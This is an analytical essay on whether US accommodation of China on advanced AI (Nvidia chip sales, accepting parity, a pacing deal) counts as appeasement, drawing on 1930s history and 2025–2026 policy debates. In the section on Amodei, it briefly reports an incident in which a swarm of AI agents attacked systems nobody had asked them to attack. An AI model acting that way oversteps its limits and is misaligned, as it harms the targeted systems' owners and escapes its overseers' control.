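# The appeasement objection to accommodating China on advanced AI

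## What counts as accommodation, and what counts as appeasement

The United States and China have the world's two leading AI industries, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to slow China's by restricting the advanced chips it can buy. Since August 2025 it has also eased some of those restrictions, struck a trade truce with Beijing and opened talks on the dangers of AI. Critics call such steps appeasement, comparing them to the concessions Britain made to Nazi Germany in the 1930s to keep the peace, which were followed by war in 1939. They expect concessions on AI to embolden an authoritarian rival and make the United States lose a lead it cannot win back. Advocates of restraint reply that fear drives most of the rivalry, on both sides, and that the 1930s are the wrong comparison.

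An accommodation is any US step that gives up some AI advantage over China, or the pursuit of it, for the sake of stability, trade or safety. It may be wise or unwise. The objectors are people who argue that accommodating China on AI is appeasement, or fails for the same reasons. The restrainers are people who argue that the United States should limit its pursuit of AI dominance over China.

AI chips are processors that can do very many calculations at once, which training and running an AI model requires. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and the industry calls the chips and data centres together "compute".

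Export controls are US rules that ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, or allow it only under licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licence applications.

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants conquest. Accommodation might calm the AI rivalry if it is mostly a security dilemma, but if China wants gains beyond its own safety, accommodation might just help China take them.

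### How a respectable word became an insult

The historian Paul Kennedy, writing in *Reading History*, describes appeasement as originally a positive idea. Kennedy's *The tradition of appeasement in British foreign policy 1865–1939* (1976) traces the practice back to some seventy years before Hitler. He defines appeasement as settling quarrels "by admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise", which does not imply weakness.

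The 1930s gave the word "appeasement" its bad reputation. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He went on to take more, and the public came to see the men who had made the concessions as cowards. In *A Time to Appease*, Kennedy writes that the accusation now implies that the appeaser is either a fool who does not recognise evil or a knave who recognises it and tries to placate it. Leaders have gone to some lengths to avoid the charge. Anthony Eden, who had resigned from the British government in the 1930s over appeasement, invaded Egypt in 1956 partly because he thought concessions to President Nasser would repeat the mistake. American officials of both parties later made the same argument about Saddam Hussein. DiMuccio (1998) complained in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, a review of the academic work, that journalists, politicians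 and even many prominent international relations scholars had virtually ignored the serious research on the subject and relied on the image left by the 1930s.

Researchers still use "appeasement" as a descriptive term, but they define it differently. Daniel Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) defines it as unilateral concessions that a state makes to a challenger, or a potential challenger, in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. This definition is narrower than Kennedy's in that it excludes negotiated compromises in which both sides give ground. It is also broader, because it includes concessions meant only to delay a war, with no aim of settling any grievance. Stephen Rock's *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) emphasizes removing the causes of a conflict. Ripsman and Levy's *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) requires concessions that are sustained and asymmetrical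 and that aim to avoid war at least in the short term. It then distinguishes three purposes: resolving a rival's grievances, quieting a lesser threat in order to face a greater one, and gaining time to rearm.

Under Kennedy's definition, almost any successful negotiation with China is appeasement, so the charge loses its force. The objectors draw a more specific warning from the 1930s, when a government tried to satisfy a rival that concessions could not satisfy. Appeasement in that sense means making concessions to satisfy a rival and so remove its reasons for conflict. Only a policy with that purpose can fail in exactly that way, although other policies can fail in ways that look similar from outside.

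### Telling appeasement from its neighbours

Three questions distinguish appeasement from the policies that people confuse with it: whether the state gives something up, whether the rival government gives anything back, and whether the state hopes to change what the rival wants rather than what it can do or what it is selling.

| Policy | Does the state give something up? | Does the rival give something back? | Does the state hope to change what the rival wants? |
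|---|---|---|---|
| Appeasement | Yes | Nothing, or much less | Yes; a satisfied rival should have no reason to fight |
| Reciprocal bargaining | Yes | Yes, of comparable worth | No; each side wants what the other holds |
| Arms control | Yes | Yes, a matching limit | No; it limits weapons whatever their owners intend |
| Détente | Usually | Usually | In part; regular dealings may soften hostility |
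| Buying time | Yes | Only delay | No; the state expects trouble and prepares for it |
| Selling for profit | Sometimes | Money from buyers, no promise from their government | No |

The buying-time row is hard to classify. Ripsman and Levy count buying time as a variety of appeasement, and Treisman's definition also covers it. It has its own row here because a government that buys time is betting that its position will improve faster than the rival's, whereas one that appeases is betting on the rival's good faith. The difference is sharp for AI, because a year's delay might help whichever country is building compute and chip factories faster, regardless of what Beijing wants.

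Détente, the easing of tension that Washington and Moscow pursued in the 1970s, is hard to classify for another reason. It consisted of many separate deals, most of them reciprocal, made in the hope that the relationship itself would change. A critic can fairly say that such a policy contains some appeasement without being able to identify a particular deal as appeasement.

Motives are also harder to see than concessions. A president can sell chips both for the revenue and in the hope of making Xi Jinping friendlier, and officials have good reason to talk about the revenue.

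### Chip sales, parity and a pacing deal

Proposals to accommodate China on AI come in three main forms, which give up different things.

Selling chips to China gives it more compute, and how much depends on the chip. Nvidia, the leading American designer, made the weakened H20 for the Chinese market. The H200, from the same Hopper generation, is roughly six times as powerful, and the still more powerful Blackwell chips have stayed off limits. A government can stop future sales at any time, but it cannot recall chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

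Accepting rough parity means living with Chinese models about as good as American ones. The United States would have to drop the Biden administration's stated objective, which *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes as keeping as large a lead as possible over China in critical technologies. This involves no transfer of hardware and no signed agreement, so China need not offer anything in return. Of the three forms, this one can come closest to appeasement in the strict sense, if the purpose is to reassure Beijing. If the purpose is to save money or to avoid the accidents that a race might cause, the concession is just as one-sided but the reasoning is different. Accepting parity is still only an idea, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the Trump administration's dealing with Beijing, was still saying that American AI labs needed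 to keep their lead.

A pacing deal is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow or limit frontier AI development together. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged American officials to raise the idea at an AI dialogue that September. It suggested starting by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing some AI research, so that competition would not cause either country to lose human control of the technology. By its terms, such a deal is arms control, because China would have to slow down as well. An objector can accept that description and still doubt that China would comply. If China cheated, the United States would have unintentionally made a unilateral concession.

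### What Washington has done since 2022

The Biden administration issued its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and updated them in October 2023 and December 2024. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk, as President Biden and President Xi had agreed at their Woodside summit the previous November, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). In January 2025, the administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

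The easing began in August 2025. Bauerle Danzman recounts that the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China (the H20, in Nvidia's case) on condition that 15 percent of the revenue went to the US Treasury. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent.

In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a one-year truce in their trade war. Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, from 20 to 10 percent (Walczyk 2025, *U.S. & China Trade Talks*). It also postponed a new export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and promised to buy soybeans. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing,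 and what they left unresolved* (2026), describes the truce's central term as a pledge by each side not to take steps the other saw as major escalations. American controls on semiconductors ranked high among those steps.

The H200 came next. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell it and comparable chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS turned this into a rule on 13 January 2026. Until then it had started from a presumption of denial, and from then on it would judge each application on its merits. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, set out the conditions:

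- The seller must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States.
- The seller must identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access by third parties.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, which allows the government to charge a 25 percent tariff.

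Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to produce that year. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance with the end-user conditions once the chips were in China.

Three summits followed in 2026. Trump went to Beijing in May, and the White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment. The list includes nothing on AI or chips. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an agreement to open a government dialogue on AI before the White House had formally confirmed one, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*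 reported at the time.

During Xi's return visit to Washington in September, the two governments formalized the dialogue. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also extended the Busan truce, but only by two months.

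A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also extends licensing to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where BIS saw a risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and its interim chief executive gave no reason for the halt, according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

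Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. The public account of what they agreed about AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that no major military operation should start without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks and his statement that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The future of the tariff truce appears to depend on another meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

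### Four decisions against the definition

The Busan truce is the easiest case to classify, because it was reciprocal bargaining. The United States gave up tariff revenue and, for a year, an export rule and some of its freedom to tighten chip controls. China gave up, for the same year, its controls on minerals that American industry needs. An objector can answer that Beijing created its half of the bargain by restricting the minerals, so Washington was making concessions to have a threat lifted. This is a serious complaint about how much Washington conceded, and about the habit such concessions might encourage. China's performance gives the complaint some support. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September Bessent said soybean purchases were on target, but US officials said rare-earth deliveries were falling short. Even so, the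 truce was an exchange and not a one-sided concession, even if China carried out its part badly. The terms also did not depend on a change in what China wanted. An American official who valued the truce as a year to find other sources of rare earths would have been buying time.

The appeasement objection has even less basis in the case of the Shenzhen understanding. Each president accepted the same limit on his own armed forces, and the limit applies to what machines may do, regardless of what either government intends. It is a minimal form of arms control, with no known text or means of verification. It would become one-sided only if the United States kept to it and China did not.

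The H20 sales of August 2025 fail the definition for a different reason. Washington gave something up and Beijing promised nothing in return, since the 15 percent came out of American companies' revenue, so the concession was as unilateral as Treisman's definition could require. But Washington haggled over whether the Treasury's cut should be 15 percent or 20, as a seller would. Bauerle Danzman argues that the administration was auctioning access to the highest bidder and had no coherent strategy towards China. If she is right, the sales were made for profit and not as part of a policy towards China, which makes it hard to call them appeasement.

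The H200 decision is harder to classify. The concession was much larger, and *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the sale, calls it both a short-term and long-term concession to Beijing. Again the payment came from the sales, and China promised nothing in return. Twenty-five percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in its last reported quarter is about $600 million, which is small compared with what either country spends on AI.

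Supporters of the policy cited revenue and market share. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had made the market-share argument for years, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The strategic version of the argument is that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers, and China will depend on a supplier that Washington controls. Tang and Tran think the policy was failing at this, because it did not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own chips. Whether or not it worked, the policy was an attempt to keep some control over China's capabilities, and a government that reasons this way is not assuming that China's intentions will improve.

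There are reasons to suspect another motive. Trump said he had discussed the arrangement with Xi, Reuters describes it as a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, and the announcement came between the Busan truce and the Beijing summit, when both governments wanted calm. If Washington approved the H200 sales to give Xi less to quarrel about, the decision fully meets the definition, and is the only one of the four that does. No public document settles whether that was the motive. Judged by the stated reasons, it was a sale, and probably a bad one if the aim was to keep China buying American.

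FDD objected partly because the sale would set a precedent for later negotiations, which it could do whatever the seller intended. The sale would have given China the chips, and officials in Beijing who watched Washington trade a national security control for a quarter of the proceeds could also reasonably infer that other controls were for sale.

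## The objection set out as an argument, and who makes it

FDD's worry about precedent is one part of a larger argument, which has four premises:

1. Emboldening: Beijing will read concessions as weakness and demand more.
2. Irreversibility: an AI lead, once lost, is hard or impossible to regain.
3. Firmness: standing firm is safer than making concessions.
4. Expansionism: China's aims go beyond its own security, so concessions will not satisfy it.

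The objectors conclude that the United States should not accommodate China on AI.

The firmness premise matters most, because anyone who accepts it has nearly accepted the conclusion, and the other three premises are mainly reasons for believing it. Concessions might embolden Beijing and still be less dangerous than a race in which both countries neglect safety, so an objector must show that concessions are more dangerous than such a race, not only that they are risky. The premise also concerns only safety. A president could accept it and still sell the chips, judging the money worth a small added risk. The dispute would then be about how small the risk is.

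The expansionism premise connects the objection to Munich. A security seeker is a state that would stop competing if it felt safe. It might ask for a second concession after the first, but it would eventually have enough. An expansionist state wants gains beyond its safety and would take them if it could do so easily, so a policy of satisfying it cannot work, however skilfully diplomats carry it out.

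The harm from a mistaken concession depends on whether the United States could reverse it. If it could win back a lost lead in a year or two, it could try a concession, watch what Beijing did and change course. If it could not regain the lead, refusing would make sense even when the concession would probably turn out well.

### Which premises the case against each accommodation needs

| Premise | Selling chips | Accepting parity | A pacing deal |
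|---|---|---|---|
| Emboldening | Enough to show harm, but not the only way | Hardly needed | Not needed, since China gives something up too |
| Irreversibility | Strengthens the case | Needed | Needed, in case China cheats |
| Firmness | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Expansionism | Strengthens the case | Needed | Not needed |

Selling chips to China could do harm through the computing they make possible, or through what Beijing infers from the sale about American resolve. An objector has to show only one of these harms.

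Accepting parity is different because it can happen without any visible act for Beijing to interpret. The danger then has to come from what China would do with AI as good as America's, and from the United States being unable to pull ahead again once it noticed what China was doing. Someone who doubts either of these has little reason to fear parity, although the concern about emboldening China would return if the United States announced that it had stopped trying to lead.

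The case against a pacing deal depends on the claim, missing from the list, that China would cheat and the United States would not find out in time. Expansionism makes cheating more likely, but a Chinese government that wanted only safety might also cheat because it suspected the Americans of cheating. A restrainer who proved that China was a security seeker would therefore answer most of the case against parity but leave much of the case against a pacing deal unanswered.

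### Weakness as the danger

The fullest statement of the objection, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher's *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), predates the chip sales. They argued that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. Pottinger was deputby national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Gallagher, a Republican, had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They were attacking President Biden's policy, which they compared to détente with the Soviet Union. They mentioned AI only briefly, listing a new dialogue on its responsible use among the meagre results of a year of American diplomacy.

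In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), a Washington Post reply to the columnist Fareed Zakaria, Pottinger and Gallagher wrote that Biden's policy "signals weakness to Beijing". They gave an example in *What Does America Want from China?* (2024). In March 2022 Biden warned Xi not to give material support to Russia's war in Ukraine. Xi gave it anyway, and Washington barely responded. Pottinger and Gallagher expected this failure to embolden Beijing to do more dangerous things, including over Taiwan. They also quoted the China scholar Rush Doshi, who wrote in *The Long Game* that China had often answered accommodation with "eventual hostility or more expansive claims".

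Pottinger and Gallagher go further than claiming that concessions embolden Beijing. They think Marxist-Leninist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable, and they cite Richard Pipes, a historian who advised President Reagan on the Soviet Union. Pipes held that failure and worries about its ability to govern would make the Soviet regime less aggressive, and that a sense of security would not. Emboldening depends on what Beijing learns about Washington, so a secret concession could not cause it. On Pipes's account, even a secret concession would do harm if it made the regime more secure. Successful reassurance would therefore be dangerous, which is the reverse of what the restrainers hope. But Pipes was writing about one regime, and Pottinger and Gallagher apply his conclusion to China largely by arguing that the two systems are alike.

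Jack Burnham (2025), an analyst at FDD, applied the argument from weakness to the H200 in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*. He thought the sale would probably make no fundamental difference to China's computing power, and that China did not even want the chips. He thought the harm was that Washington had shown how much it feared a rupture in trade. His objection relies on emboldening and, at least for chips, does not require irreversibility.

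Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this reading some support in July 2025, when he described the return of H20 sales as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). His account makes the H20 decision look more like a bargain than its published terms do. It also means that Chinese pressure over minerals had helped loosen an American control on chips, which would have given Chinese officials good reason to try it again.

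### Computing power as the danger

Most objections to actual chip sales have been about the chips themselves. On 28 July 2025, twenty national security experts called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep" in an open letter to Lutnick, published by the advocacy group ARI (2025). They described the H20 as a powerful accelerator of China's most advanced AI work and warned that it endangered America's economic and military edge. The signatories named in ARI's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* include Pottinger; David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council; Oren Cass, the founder of the think tank American Compass; and a former Pentagon official who served under President Obama.

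John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, had written to Lutnick ten days earlier. According to the summary in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), he complained that the H20 easily outperformed anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, especially in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. In the letter itself (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), Moolenaar asked how many chips would go to China, who would receive them, and what had changed since the government banned them. The last question is a reasonable test for any accommodation, because a government that can say what has changed is less likely to be giving way to pressure.

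The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took a similar position on the H200 chip. In *Don't Feed the Beast*, Jeff Smith (2025) called selling it to China a "colossal mistake" because the leaders of China's AI industry had repeatedly named computing power and memory as their main constraint. He would reconsider export controls if China learned to make comparable chips at comparable scale. His objection therefore depends on China's current inability to do so, and he makes no argument about how Beijing would interpret the sale.

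Smith and Burnham reach the same verdict, but Smith thinks H200 chips are worth a great deal to China and Burnham thinks they matter little. Smith's case is much weaker if Burnham is right about the chips; otherwise, Burnham has overlooked the larger harm. Officials who cite both should decide which they believe, because a show of resolve elsewhere might repair a loss of credibility but would not bring back the chips.

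Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has followed the chip rules more closely than most of the objectors. He called Trump's H200 decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment 2025). When the Commerce Department turned the decision into a regulation in January 2026, he judged the policy strategically incoherent and impossible to enforce.

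### Holding the chips and keeping the talks

Doshi is harder to classify. He worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, and he agrees with Pottinger and Gallagher that Beijing intends to reshape the international order. But he was among the critics who answered their essay in *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024). He defended "tactical reassurance", or telling Beijing clearly what Washington is and is not doing on matters such as technology and Taiwan, so that a suspicious government does not assume the worst. He did not expect this to resolve the two countries' fundamental disagreements, so it is not appeasement in the strict sense. He pointed out that the Biden administration also tightened its chip controls and began screening American investment in China in the same year that it stepped up diplomacy.

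Doshi accepts the premise that accommodation emboldens Beijing when Washington gives something up. He wrote that Trump, in his first term, was willing to compromise on his own technology and tariff policies in return for Chinese purchases of farm goods and energy that would help him win votes, and that Beijing "did not see this as strength". By that standard, the H200 chip sale looks dangerous, but a channel for reporting AI incidents does not.

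Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took the same approach in office. In a September 2022 speech, three weeks before the first chip controls, he said the United States should seek the largest possible lead, replacing its older aim of staying just a couple of generations ahead. The Geneva talks on AI risk followed less than two years later. Sullivan and Doshi thus oppose accommodation on chips but don't treat every conversation with Beijing as a concession.

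These writers rarely use the word "appeasement" when writing about AI. In their 2024 essay, Pottinger and Gallagher write of "appeasing" Iran, but in the same sentence they describe Biden's China policy as "a mix of rivalry and engagement". Their comparison with the 1930s, in The Washington Post, is about economics. They argue that China's party-led economy should no more deter Washington from a tough policy than Germany's similar economy should have in the 1930s. Smith does not use the word "appeasement" at all. Détente is the more common comparison, and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute has also applied it to Trump's dealings with Beijing.

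An objector who compares a chip sale to Munich is claiming that it will make a war more likely. That claim needs much stronger evidence than the one implied by a comparison to détente, which is that the United States will get a poor bargain from a rival that goes on competing.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development and stop chip sales to China. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer, but China would get a share of the benefits only after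 it gave up competing.

Others at Anthropic have argued for the chip controls in detail. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the company, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic said America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

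By September 2026 Amodei had come to think that the leaders themselves were moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

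In the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, an article on the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reply. The two requests are connected because Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects before China pulls ahead, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. A country that is a year ahead can use that year to work on safety, but selling chips to its rival shortens the lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is shorter than that, the United States has to lengthen it or persuade China to slow down too, and he wants to try both.

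Amodei (2026) took the same position two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and summed up his plan for China as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also praised the White House for setting up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. So he supports a verifiable pacing deal, but opposes chip sales to China and a Chinese lead in AI.

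Amodei fears that a Chinese lead would put projects linked to the Communist Party in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Emboldening hardly figures in this reasoning. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, and that Amodei does not show how a better model would overcome a shortage of these. This is a fair criticism. Bauschard also accuses him of assuming that AI which might escape human control would nevertheless obey Beijing. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that military dominance could follow if they avoided it.

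Other critics have turned the objection against Amodei himself. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a slowdown would hurt the United States in the race to superintelligence. Leavy argued that it would also hurt the United States in the competition to supply the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. Amodei's limit partly answers this, because it rules out slowing by more than the lead. But someone has to measure the lead, and Leavy thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models.

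Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing would not agree to a slowdown that left it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain a pacing deal that binds both countries. Washington would have to be willing to ease the pressure once China agreed, and an objector who believes in irreversibility would find that the hardest step to accept.

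### What the objectors would do instead

Pottinger and Gallagher want a general strategy of pressure. They recommend raising American defence spending from about three percent of GDP to four or five, with an extra $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan. They would end China's normal trade status and extend export bans like the chip controls to quantum computing and biotechnology. They would pursue intensive diplomacy only when both governments could see that the United States was stronger. They deny seeking regime change, although Doshi points out that they define victory as a China free from communist dictatorship.

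Objectors who focus on chips ask for less. In December 2025, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill that would have barred the Commerce Department from licensing more advanced chips for China than it already allowed, for thirty months. Trump announced the H200 decision a few days later. Senators of both parties pressed for tighter controls again in November 2026, after allegations involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

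McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, gives the most specific list. He welcomed the November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban the Dutch company ASML from exporting to China a whole class of machines that print circuits onto chips. McGuire also describes a gap in the existing rules, which let American sellers supply AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms located in the United States. He suspects that chips may have passed through one such firm to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations.

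None of these chip measures requires Washington to stop talking to Beijing about AI. An objector could support all of them and still welcome the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

### Selling chips to stay ahead

Some people defend chip sales while sharing the objectors' goal of American dominance. They argue from market share, as Jensen Huang did for Nvidia, that Chinese chipmakers that lose orders have less money to improve their products, and that Chinese engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to change supplier later.

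*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, defends the H200 decision partly on the grounds that the American ban had been achieving exactly what China wanted. It adds that China would get good American chips but not the best.

*Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a New York Times opinion essay from December 2025, challenges the administration's claim that chip sales would keep China "addicted" to American products. Within days of Trump's announcement, there were reports that China would invest another $70 billion in making its own chips, which is good evidence that Beijing would not let the purchases stop its programme. But the essay also reports that Chinese companies rushed to buy the H200, placing orders that Chinese chipmakers might otherwise have won, as the sellers intended. Neither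 fact settles the main question, which is whether the lost orders slowed Chinese chipmakers more than the imported chips helped Chinese AI developers.

Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if Beijing believes Washington would cut off the supply. Resuming sales during a negotiation over minerals makes that threat harder to believe.

The restrainers want accommodation because they think pursuing dominance is itself dangerous, whereas the sellers want dominance and dispute how to achieve it. A seller therefore has no reason to accept parity, and might oppose a pacing deal as firmly as Pottinger would. A restrainer might oppose the H200 sale, arguing that more compute in China makes both countries race faster. If American imports don't slow the growth of China's chip industry, the sellers' argument fails, but the restrainers' argument is unaffected.

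## What happened in the 1930s, and whether AI rivalry with China resembles it

Calling chip sales to China appeasement implies that Britain and France could have stopped Hitler with little loss, but instead gave him what he asked for and so brought on a worse war. Historians dispute most of that claim. Even if it is right, it applies to AI only if the rivalry with China resembles the 1930s in the ways that mattered.

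### From the naval agreement to the guarantee of Poland

Hitler came to power in January 1933 in Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed after the First World War. The treaty also barred German troops from the Rhineland, next to France and Belgium, and forbade Germany to unite with Austria. Record (2005) writes in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, a study for the US Army War College, that British opinion began to turn against the treaty within months of its signing in 1919. Few British politicians would have fought to enforce it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2006) notes in *The Pity of Peace* that in January 1934 the British government proposed letting the German army treble to 300,000 men.

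The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 was the closest the decade came to a deal on arms parity. It allowed Germany a fleet, including submarines, of up to 35 percent of the Royal Navy's tonnage. This broke the Versailles treaty, but the British expected Hitler to rearm anyway and preferred a ceiling to none. Germany had so few ships that it could build as fast as it liked for years without reaching the ceiling, and Hitler repudiated the agreement in 1939. The extra ships made little difference at first. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) points out that at the time of Munich the German navy had only three pocket battleships ready to fight and a handful of submarines. The agreement did diplomatic damage sooner, because Britain had not consulted France, and Mussolini, who was about to invade Abyssinia, concluded that the British were too afraid of Hitler to oppose him.

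In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine, and he later admitted that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. But France had no force ready to send. Its peacetime army was a small core that reservists would fill out for a defensive war, and its chief of staff said that none of its units could go to war at once. Record considers the remilitarization of the Rhineland a greater strategic disaster than Munich. France's alliances in Eastern Europe were useful only if France would attack Germany from the west, and its allies could now see that it would not.

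Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Hitler then turned to Czechoslovakia, where more than three million Germans lived, many of them in the border region called the Sudetenland. He demanded the region, but he wanted to take the whole country by war. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to negotiate. On 27 September Chamberlain's envoy told Hitler that if France fought for the Czechs, Britain would support France. Hitler dropped his threat to invade, and at Munich two days later Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have the Sudetenland without a fight. The Czechs had no seat at the conference. They lost their mountain frontier and its fortifications, and without these their 35 divisions could not hope to hold off the 37 that Germany had in the field.

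Hitler complained that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague, but he entered the city in March 1939, less than six months after the Munich agreement. The occupation gave Germany the Skoda works, one of Europe's main arms manufacturers, as well as 469 tanks, 1,502 aircraft and $28.3 million in gold, by HistoryNet's count. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, though they had no practical means of doing so. In August Stalin, who doubted that they would fight, made a pact with Hitler. Just before he attacked Poland, Hitler told his generals: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

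That remark is the best evidence from the 1930s for the premise that concessions embolden an adversary. But Hitler had backed down a year earlier, when he thought the British might fight.

### Misjudgment, or time to rearm

Record largely accepts the older explanation of British policy, that Chamberlain misjudged Hitler, but he thinks the mistake was easier to make than it now looks. Until March 1939 Hitler had asked only for land where Germans lived, so a reasonable person could think his aims were limited. He had described much larger aims in *Mein Kampf*, but most observers dismissed his racial theories as propaganda for a German audience. Chamberlain could not imagine that any European leader would want to repeat the First World War.

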